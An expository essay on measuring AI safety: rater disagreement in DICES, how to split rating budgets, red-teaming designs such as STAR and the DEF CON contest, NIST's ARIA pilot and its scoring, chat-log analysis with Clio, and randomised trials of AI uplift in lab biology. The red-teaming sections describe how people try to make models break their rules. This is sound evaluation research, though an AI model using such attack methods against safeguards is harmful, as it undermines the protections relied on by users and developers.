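Suppose 30% of the public would call a certain reply unsafe. A panel of three random raters will label it unsafe by majority vote about 22% of the time, and two such panels will give different labels about a third of the time. Larger panels would label it safe more reliably, but the label would still hide the 30%. A developer might accept the reply if those people were spread evenly across the population, but if they included nearly everyone in one ethnic or religious group, the label would hide a serious problem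 for that group. The automated judge in MLCommons' safety benchmark was trained partly on majority votes of three raters, which don't record any disagreement among them.

In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues released DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset that preserves disagreement among raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which 123 raters from diverse backgrounds each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with AI systems, for a total of about 43,000 ratings. Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, often with no record of who gave each one.

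Because everyone judged the same conversations, a researcher can separate how strict the raters are from how safe the conversations are. If one person calls 60% of the conversations unsafe and another 20%, the conversations can't explain the gap. Likewise, if older raters object to a conversation more often than younger ones, it isn't because they read different text.

Even 123 raters are too few for very fine comparisons between groups. Four equal groups would have about 30 people each, so two groups' ratings of a single conversation would need to differ by roughly 25 percentage points to stand out from sampling error. Averaging over all 350 conversations reduces some of the noise, but the same 30 people judge every conversation, so a group that happened to be unusually strict would still skew the average.

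Mei and colleagues cite several studies in which raters' backgrounds influenced their labels. Most rating studies could not check for this. In their review, 29% of the papers gave no demographic information, and among those that gave some, 12% reported gender and 9% country of residence. Pandita and colleagues treated the DICES raters as one pool and left demographic groups for later work, so their results show how much disagreement between individuals matters, but not how much groups differ.

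### More items or more raters per item

A budget for ratings can go towards more items or more ratings of each item. With N items and K ratings per item, the total is N × K. Suppose a team can afford 1,000 ratings and wants to know how often people consider a chatbot's replies unsafe. In an invented example, the average is 30%, the variance between items is 0.05, and the variance between ratings of the same item is 0.16. If a different person gives every rating, the variance formula from the medical example becomes:

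variance of the average ≈ (0.05 ÷ N) + (0.16 ÷ 1,000)

The way the team divides its budget doesn't change the second term, so the average is most precise when N is as large as possible. A different split is better if the team wants to know how much people disagree about each reply.

| Ratings per item | Items | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error for one evenly contested reply |
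|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 50 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.0 points | 22 points |
| 40 | 25 | 4.6 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 7.2 points | 5 points |

The formula also leaves out the fact that the same few people often rate everything. If strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 14 points, an average from three raters will have a standard error of at least eight points, however many items they rate.

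Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this choice with real ratings of machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated each system's version of each of 181 documents, and the researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They then asked how often one study would confirm another:

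stable ranking probability = pairs of studies in which the second confirms the first ÷ all pairs of studies

The second study confirms the first if every statistically significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant again. A single reversal counts as a failure, so the result depends mostly on systems of similar quality, whose rankings are most likely to change.

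For the same number of ratings, one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings per document on half as many documents. For English–German, rankings were also roughly twice as stable when one person rated every system's version of a document as when outputs were assigned to raters without restriction. A strict rater's effect then largely cancels out, as the effect of a hard scenario does in a trial where both groups face it. Adjusting scores for each rater's average and spread helped most in studies that had not grouped outputs this way.

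Pandita and colleagues reached a different recommendation using DICES and their own simulation. They compared how closely the safety labels of two simulated models matched human ratings. The first model's labels came from the same pool as the human ratings, and the second model was identical except that the researchers changed 30% of its labels at random. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could detect that the first model was better, and for the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

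They ran the simulation in two ways. The first drew raters at random for each conversation separately, treating the ratings of different conversations as unrelated. The second used the same randomly drawn raters for every conversation, so a strict rater stayed strict throughout. They made a similar comparison with a large set of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity, where the second method used the same raters within each batch of 20 comments.

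| Data and measure | Ratings treated as unrelated: total (per item) | Ratings linked by rater: total (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, average error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Toxicity, average error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |

When the simulation kept track of raters, the best design for average error on DICES changed from 25 conversations with 40 ratings each to 10 conversations with 100 each. The total stayed at 1,000 ratings. The evidence was weaker, with the p-value rising from 0.020 to 0.032. The highest number of ratings per conversation tested was 100, so the best number could be higher.

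Average error compares the split of opinion a model predicts with the actual split. If 30% of people object, a model that predicts 10% does worse than one that predicts 30%. Estimating the actual split takes many ratings. Accuracy uses only the most common label for each item, however close the vote was. When the researchers changed only 20% of the second model's labels, average error could separate the two models on DICES with 2,500 linked ratings, while accuracy could not even with 50,000.

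These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies had different aims. Riley and colleagues wanted a stable ranking of systems by average quality, for which the spread of opinion on any one document hardly matters. Pandita and colleagues wanted to know which model best reproduces human opinion, as a team would when choosing an automated safety judge. The raters also differed, since professional translators share training and detailed guidelines, whereas the DICES raters were chosen for their different backgrounds. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not suit untrained raters or other tasks, and they tested no more than two ratings per item in this comparison.

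The number of items needed also depends on how the models differ. Real translation systems do well on some documents and badly on others, so a small sample of documents can give the wrong ranking. In the DICES simulation, the worse model's errors were spread at random over all conversations, so ten conversations could be enough to reveal them. But a real safety judge might fail only on conversations about self-harm, and a sample of ten could easily contain none. The case for 100 ratings per item is therefore weaker when a team doesn't know where the failures are.

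A team checking whether an update has made a chatbot less safe is asking much the same question as Riley and colleagues. It could reasonably start by collecting one rating on each of many replies, with the same person judging the old and new replies to each prompt. A team testing an automated judge on contested topics needs many ratings per item, but should still include enough conversations to cover the different ways the judge could fail. Both teams should record an anonymous identifier for each rater, because without it later analysts can't tell whether an unsafe rating reflects a strict rater or an unsafe reply.

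## Red teaming, field tests and chat logs

Raters judge replies that a model has already produced, whereas red teaming, field tests and chat logs show how people use the system. In red teaming, people try to make the system break its rules. In a field test, they use it for an ordinary task, such as planning a meal. Chat logs record what the public does with it when no researcher has set a task. None of these designs randomly assigns some people to use the system and others to go without it, so they can show what happened during use but not what would have happened otherwise.

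### Why two red teams find different problems

The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations, in which "red" attackers tested "blue" defenders. In AI red teaming, red teamers converse with a model, and annotators read the conversations and decide whether the model broke a rule. Red teamers look for failures that benchmarks don't yet cover, so they usually have a lot of freedom to improvise, which makes the exercise hard to repeat.

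Even two identical teams can find different faults. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of conversations. A team that holds 100 conversations has a 63% chance of seeing it, and the chance that only one of two such teams sees it is 46%. If each team holds 300 conversations, the chance that only one sees it falls to 9%.

Real red teams differ from one another. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue that people with open-ended instructions tend to look for weaknesses they already know or can easily exploit, especially when the organisers reward them for finding harms that are easy to identify. They also note that most red teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most attacks were in English.

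The STAR researchers compared what different red teams had covered, using up to 4,000 conversations from each of four collections. Anthropic published one collection in 2022. Another came from a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where people attacked eight models. The third came from the STAR project itself, and the fourth from ordinary users of a proprietary system who had flagged its behaviour as undesirable. Software sorted all the conversations into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers named the groups. The table shows the share of each collection's conversations that fell into each of five groups.

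| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Images and software | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

Each red team spent much of its effort on subjects that the others barely touched, and none matched what users complained about. Advice, software and refusals were the main themes of 55% of the flagged conversations but only 2% of STAR's. STAR's emphasis was intentional, since it instructed its attackers to use attacks involving hate speech and stereotypes. The collections also differ in models, dates and attackers, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the instructions.

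The length of a session matters too, because some failures appear only after many turns. STAR encouraged red teamers to take 10 to 15 turns but let them decide when to stop. The average was 16.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 11.3. The effect of length is hard to learn from such data, because if people stop as soon as they succeed, short sessions will look more successful than long ones, even if longer sessions give an attacker a better chance. To measure the effect, organisers would have to assign session lengths at random.

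### Structured instructions in STAR

STAR ("SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming") gives red teamers a brief that software assembles from a template, instead of an open one. The brief specifies a rule they should try to make the model break, a level of effort (low, medium or high) and a kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also specifies a demographic group to target. The red teamer chooses a topic before starting.

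The software combines these elements at random, so researchers can compare how often the model fails under different instructions, as they would in an experiment. But STAR does not assign anyone to go without the model, so it is not a trial of whether the model harms people.

Two annotators then rate each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain their ratings. For attacks on a demographic group, STAR normally chooses annotators who belong to that group. Medical professionals judge conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers judge those about public discourse. If the two ratings are at least two points apart, an arbitrator reads the conversation and both explanations, then adds a third rating. STAR keeps all three ratings so that analysts can still see the disagreement.

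In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, and 286 people worked as annotators or arbitrators. Many did both jobs, so there were 313 participants. They spent 1,614 hours on red teaming and 1,622 on annotation, or about 23 minutes of paid work per conversation. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, another run of the same size would cost about $65,000, excluding recruitment and management. Testing another model would cost about as much as testing the first, because red teamers would have to hold new conversations with it.

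The annotators' identity affected the results. Those from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For annotators from outside the group, the text of *STAR* gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The tables also give these outside annotators a rate of about 41% for hate speech and for stereotypes separately, which is hard to reconcile with any of the combined figures. It is therefore safer to assume a gap of about six points than one of fifteen. Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the rate was 50% for annotators from the targeted group and 41% for the others. The difference on stereotypes was small enough that it could be due to chance.

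Even this smaller gap is uncertain, because only 17% of the conversations had annotators from both inside and outside the targeted group, so the two sets of annotators mostly read different text. The statistical test also compared simple proportions, which ignores that each annotator rated dozens of conversations and may have been consistently strict or lenient. The annotators' written explanations make a real difference more plausible. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often gave the model credit for a disclaimer, but also more often objected when it failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

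Attackers who belonged to the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison covered only race and gender, and all the attackers had structured instructions, so it doesn't show that a doctor and a layperson would find the same medical failures, or that attackers would find the same things if they chose their own targets.

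The random combinations also showed that some pairings of race and gender changed how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, although neither race nor gender clearly did so alone. The model did worse for some groups of non-white women. Simpler instructions could have missed this pattern. Findings this specific need a lot of data. Four racial groups and two genders make eight combinations, so 100 conversations for each would take 800. Splitting them further into three age bands would take 2,400.

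### Whether STAR makes red teaming repeatable

A second team could follow STAR's template much more closely than an instruction to "find problems". Weidinger and colleagues present the template as a way to make results from different exercises comparable. But they report no second run with new participants, so they have shown that the procedure is easier to copy but not that repeating it produces similar results.

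They could test part of this claim with existing data by splitting the red teamers and annotators at random into two halves and checking whether both halves found the same weaknesses. This would show how much the results depend on the particular people involved, but not how much they depend on the way the organisers recruited or trained those people. To test that, a separate organisation would have to run the exercise on the same model.

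Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale. Some disagreement came from the instructions. Annotators differed, for example, on whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype "promotes" it, and on whether the model was at fault when an attacker had pushed it into a bad reply. Better definitions could reduce this disagreement, but people would still differ on what they find offensive.

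Arbitrators often weighed both explanations instead of simply picking a side. That makes their verdicts easier to examine, but one arbitrator's careful reasoning doesn't show that another would reach the same verdict. A future study could have two arbitrators judge some conversations separately.

Structure also has practical limits. Participants can follow only so many instructions at once, and a fixed brief may limit how specialists use their expertise. Matching annotators to groups makes recruitment harder, and the researchers could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted. They tested one model in English with participants living in the United States. They did not disclose the detailed safety rules, so an outside team could copy the method but not the exact test.

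Developers need structured red teaming, with the same instructions for both versions, to tell whether a model has improved since the last one. If they want to find unfamiliar dangers, they should also include open-ended red teaming and let some testers ignore the instructions.

### Three kinds of test in one pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined red teaming with field tests and scripted prompts in a pilot, ARIA 0.1. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications, each built for one or more of three scenarios.

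The scenarios use everyday tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that this lets NIST study how people seek information without using private data or dangerous material. The prompt counts in the table come from NIST's published materials (2025).

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands for | Scripted prompts |
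|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later events | Access to dangerous or private information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits a user's diet and preferences | Worse performance for some groups | 8 |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Confident false statements | 5 |

A stand-in is safe to reuse, but an application may handle it differently from the risk it represents. The application might guard plot twists well and dangerous biological information badly, or the reverse. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) planned to examine in each round of testing how well the scenarios approximate the real risks.

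Every application went through all three kinds of test. The scripted prompts for the meal planner asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for Independence Day, then changed the requirements to suit a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy or a person with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the application violate its guardrails, the requirements on what it should reveal and withhold. Field testers first talked freely with the application about any subject, then used it for the assigned task until they had the information they needed.

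A violation could mean giving out prohibited information or withholding permitted information, so an application that refused everything would never reveal a spoiler but would still fail. Red teamers also reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort they needed. Unlike a list of successful attacks, these reports give a later team some idea of how hard the first team tried.

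Field testers filled in a questionnaire about the quality of the answers, whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to follow its advice. This comes closer to measuring a real outcome than rating the text does, but it still measures what people say they would do. NIST did not check whether testers cooked the recommended meal or whether it made anyone ill.

### What happened to the labels

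Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, producing 1,582 sets of answers in five categories. Four of the annotators worked on the risk category, which asked whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST gives the counts for this question before and after a step called calibration.

| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, a violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
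| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| No determination | 223 | none listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Annotators made no determination when they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. After calibration, violations fell from 29% to 18% of the definite answers.

Under the programme's plan in December 2024, set out in the design document by Schwartz and colleagues, annotators would regularly discuss difficult cases and settle differences by consensus in a formal review. Where they could not agree, NIST would keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. The plan doesn't establish what calibration did to the pilot's labels. Calibration involved more than changing some answers from "yes" to "no", because 697 answers dropped out of the count. The remaining 267 are also too few to be a single verdict on each of the 508 dialogues.

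The fall from 29% to 18% cannot be explained without a record of which answers the reviewers merged, changed or removed. The reviewers may have corrected mistaken reports of violations, combined duplicate labels that were more common among the violations, or left out the dialogues that were hardest to judge. Someone repeating the pilot would need to know which of these happened, because each would affect the violation rate differently.

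Even the calibrated figure is not the rate at which ordinary users would encounter a violation, because it includes dialogues in which red teamers were trying to cause one. A useful estimate of that rate would count only field tests and need a sample of people and tasks that resembles real use.

### How ARIA turns answers into a score

NIST combines the labels and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's structure as a measurement tree. Individual answers are the leaves, and each branch summarises the answers below it, so a reader can trace a high score back to the questions that caused it.

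The pilot's tree puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. It summarises the annotators' answers and the users' answers separately, then averages the two. Scripted tests have no users, so their score comes only from annotators. The overall score is the highest of the three results:

overall score = maximum of (scripted tests, red teaming, field tests)

Taking the maximum prevents a good result in one kind of test from hiding a bad one in another, but it also makes the overall score sensitive to noise. If the true score were 3 in all three tests and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the overall score would average about 3.8.

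The published scores come from three applications, each built on a different model and designed for a different task. They draw on 196 annotated sessions, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The table also shows scores recalculated from only the five questions annotators answered in every kind of test. These cover whether the application worked as claimed and addressed the request, as well as guardrail violations, out-of-date information and signs of user dissatisfaction.

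| Application and measure | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner, published | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Meal planner, five shared questions | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |
| TV application, published | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| TV application, five shared questions | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Travel application, published | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Travel application, five shared questions | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |

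In the published scores, the meal planner looks worst on scripted prompts and best in field tests, while the TV application shows the opposite order. The scripted results alone would suggest that the meal planner was much riskier than the TV application, but the field tests would suggest that the TV application was riskier.

The recalculation supports only half of this reversal. The meal planner's scores hardly change, so its pattern doesn't come from using different questions. The TV application's field score falls from 4.29 to 2.88, below its red-teaming score. The published score was high largely because users found the answers unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The typical field tester gave the application a risk score of zero on the question about spoilers.

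A question about low-value information also contributed to the TV application's field score. Annotators gave all three applications almost the same score on it, about 7.4 in field tests and 4.7 in red teaming, so it raised the field scores but didn't help distinguish the applications. The index measures "validity and reliability" risk, which includes poor service as well as unsafe behaviour, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean an application is more dangerous.

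### What the reversal can show

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have struggled with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled the way people plan meals.

If users had overlooked problems in the field tests, annotators should still have found them when they read the dialogues. But annotators gave the field-test dialogues a score of 2.84 on the shared questions, compared with 6.30 for the scripted ones. Overlooked problems may help to explain why users gave lower risk scores than annotators within the field tests, but they can't explain most of the gap between scripted and field testing.

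The other two explanations remain possible, and so does chance. The scripts had only three to eight prompts per scenario. Even if each prompt were an independent trial, an application that passed all three TV prompts could have a true failure rate as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). For eight passes out of eight, the limit would be 31%. NIST did not carry sampling error through the tree, so the published scores have no intervals to show which differences are larger than noise. It also warns against comparing scores across the three applications.

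The results are therefore weak evidence about whether benchmarks in general exaggerate or miss harm. The scripts were only meant to confirm that an application could do what its developer claimed, while a safety benchmark such as AILuminate uses thousands of prompts. The pilot still gives a reason to check whether a scripted test resembles real use before relying on its score. A better comparison would use many more prompts, ask the same questions in all three kinds of test and replay the field testers' opening messages automatically. If the replayed messages produced low risk scores too, the gap would more likely be due to the scripts' wording than to automation.

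ARIA's published instructions and questionnaires make the evaluation easier to repeat. The plan also required every application to start each session in the same state and stay unchanged throughout testing. These requirements protect intervention fidelity better than testing a public chatbot would. A common interface hides each application's name, so testers' opinions of a company are less likely to affect their answers.

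Some of the work is still hard to scale. Schwartz and colleagues say that scenarios take specialists a long time to develop and that annotation would initially be entirely manual. Automating annotation could lose the contextual detail that the programme exists to collect. NIST planned to release anonymised dialogues after each round, which would let other teams relabel them without recruiting new testers. The resource page for NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* programme lists plans, interface code and workshop materials, but not the dialogues. NIST has since published a manual for planning similar evaluations, dated September 2026.

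ARIA was a research pilot, and NIST (2024) states that the programme is not for reporting, oversight or certification. That limit is sensible because the scores came from 19 field testers. A regulator could reuse the design but would need larger samples and error estimates before setting a pass mark.

### What chat logs add

A few dozen testers will reveal little about behaviour that only one user in a thousand shows. Companies that run chatbots already hold records of millions of conversations, in which people chose their own topics and were not acting as test subjects. The companies can study these records without recruiting anyone, but they need a way to do so without having staff read private messages.

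Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose. *Clio* (2024) describes how it uses AI models to find patterns across millions of conversations with Claude models, much as Google Trends does for web searches. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, outlines the main steps. A model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and removes groups with too few conversations or users. A model then checks the summary of each group for remaining private information. The full system also arranges the groups into a hierarchy.

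These steps make Clio better at finding common uses than rare harms. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, an analyst would not see a dangerous pattern that appeared in only 40, unless the software merged it into a larger group. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer patterns but make it easier to identify the people involved. The extraction step can also hide harms, because a description such as "asks for advice about medication" could cover both a safe exchange and one in which the user misunderstood the dose.

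For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users about their perceptions of the chatbot. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest cues.

This finding is important for smaller studies. If one user in a hundred is heavily attached to a chatbot, a trial with 1,000 people would include only about ten such users, too few to study closely. Those ten could also come to serious harm while the average over all participants barely changed. Logs can show how common such use is and help researchers decide whom to recruit for a closer study.

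Logs alone cannot show whether the chatbot caused the attachment. Heavy use might make people lonelier, lonely people might use the chatbot more, or a bereavement might cause both. A survey can measure how users feel, but people who answer it may differ from those who don't, and a single survey cannot show how they would have felt without the chatbot. Phang and colleagues ran a separate four-week randomised trial of how different forms of use affect well-being.

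When a classifier labels millions of conversations, its mistakes are likely to matter far more than sampling error, as with AILuminate's automated judge. Researchers can estimate how often the classifier is wrong by having people label a random sample of conversations, including some it did not flag. They should repeat this check for each language and user group, because a classifier that recognises distress in English may miss it in other languages.

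### Who can repeat a log study

A provider can run the same analysis every month for little more than the cost of computing. But if the result changes, the cause may be a different model, a new group of users or an update to the classifier. Running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations would separate the effect of the update from the other two. The provider can do this only if it still has the old classifier and its privacy rules allow it to keep the conversations.

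Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Schwartz and colleagues note that organisations often record how their AI systems perform in use, but typically don't collect the data under standard research protocols or release them for research. Another team could apply a published method to a different chatbot to test whether a finding holds more widely, but it could not check whether the first company had counted its own conversations correctly.

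Outside researchers could ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, but people with embarrassing or distressing conversations may be less willing to take part. A provider could also run the researchers' analysis on its own servers and return only totals. This would protect users better than handing over the logs, but the researchers would still have to trust the provider's account of which conversations it included. An auditor with supervised access to a random sample could check that selection and the classifier's labels.

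## Randomised trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks

A randomised human uplift study, unlike red teaming, field tests and chat logs, has a control group to show what people can do without the AI system. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the system.

Such studies are most in demand in biology, where people fear that a chatbot could give an untrained person skills that used to take years to learn. Models already outscore experts on several tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practical judgement, which written tests don't measure.

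### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The AI group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

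All participants attempted the same five tasks with low-risk materials. Three "core" tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and supplies. The staff who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

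| Outcome | AI plus internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task: measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Extension task: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, one or two lucky participants could substantially change a result like this.

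The results on individual tasks look more favourable to AI. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where a one-sided test for a benefit gave a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed the task, compared with 63% of the other group, and the p-value fell to 0.025. That comparison is less reliable, because excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance created by random assignment. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and across the trial more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

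Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that was not in their registered plan. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that access to AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it estimates a ratio of 1.3, although the observed ratio was below 1. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. This is a reasonable way to handle sparse data, but it assumes that AI has similar effects on all five tasks.

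The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices like these a very large advantage, and weak evidence that they gave a modest one. It doesn't directly test the much stronger models released since.

Results differed for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a roughly fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat those scores on three. An evaluator who relied on the computer tasks alone would have been far more alarmed than one who relied on the laboratory trial. The studies also differed in participants and design, so the contrast doesn't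 isolate the effect of hands-on work, but it does show that a cheaper human study can't simply replace a more expensive one.

### What it cost, and what another model would cost

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a post by a member of the trial's team on the lessons of the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session.

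For comparison, the post estimates that it cost $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, and $2.9 million to build LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark. It concludes that money is less of a barrier to doing more trials than people assume, and that the main shortage is of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations.

The point about staff has some independent support. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Ten had worked on only one such study, and in later rounds of recruitment the interviewees kept suggesting people already on RAND's list. But money matters too, as one interviewee who studied legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.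 METR's view also comes from a trial that had already found funders, and the post advertises jobs at Active Site.

The comparison with benchmarks holds only for first runs. METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. One of RAND's interviewees said nearly the opposite, that a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run" because another model needs new participants. Both can be right because "adding a model" can mean different things. The table assumes that participants earn $20 an hour and attend for 148 hours, the average in the Active Site trial, and excludes materials, laboratory space and staff.

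| What the team adds | New participants | Their pay | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that the existing AI group may also use | None | None | The effect of a larger choice of models |
| A separate group for that model in the same trial | About 77 | $230,000 | The effect of that model |
| A trial of a model released later | About 153, with a new control group | $450,000 | The effect of that model at the later date |
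| A benchmark run on another model | None | None | That model's score |

METR's claim fits the first row. A regulator who wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one needs the second or third. If experience and reusable equipment halved the cost of every trial after the first, testing two models in turn would cost $2.85 million, about as much as building LAB-Bench, and testing ten would cost over $10 million. LAB-Bench would need only model queries for each of the ten.

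METR responds that a benchmark loses much of its value once models outperform experts on it, which often happens within months. A low score can help rule out danger, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's knowledge, however cheap the benchmark is to run. This is a good reason to pay for some trials, though each new trial is still expensive.

### How many people a trial needs

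The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the team wants to detect. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p₁ is the control group's 6.6%, a rise of 15 percentage points makes p₂ 21.6%. The sum in brackets is then 0.231 and the squared difference is 0.0225, so the trial needs about 81 people per group.

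| Rise to detect | Success rate with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 21.6% | 81 |
| 10 points | 16.6% | 157 |
| 5 points | 11.6% | 515 |
| 2 points | 8.6% | 2,750 |

The Active Site trial was thus about the right size to detect a rise of 15 points, METR's example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. It was far too small to detect a rise of five points, even though that would increase the number of novices who succeeded by three-quarters.

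These figures are rough because the formula assumes that success rates follow a bell curve from one trial to the next, which is a poor assumption when only four or five people in a group succeed. For this reason, Hong and colleagues replaced their planned test with Fisher's exact test, which usually needs more people. A common correction raises 81 to roughly 95 and 515 to roughly 555.

The trial was underpowered because the control group succeeded less often than the team had predicted. From pilot work, the team expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power on a one-sided test. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, about a third of the expected rate. The same relative improvement is much harder to detect when the starting rate is low. Detecting a doubling from 18.8% takes about 86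 people per group, compared with about 318 from 6.6%. The team later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, a mix of specialists and forecasters with strong track records. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. After they learned the results, their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat with newer models was 7%. If that were right and the control group stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 62,000 people per group to detect the difference. The forecast could easily be too low, since progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' expectations. Even so, a team could repeat the trial at the same size and learn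 little about whether the true effect was small or zero.

A much larger trial would also be slow and expensive. With two groups of 515 people, pay alone would cost about $3 million at $20 an hour. A laboratory that could take 153 people at a time would need seven rounds of eight weeks, which is over a year. New models would appear during that time, so the extra participants would make the estimate more precise, but it would be an average over several generations of AI.

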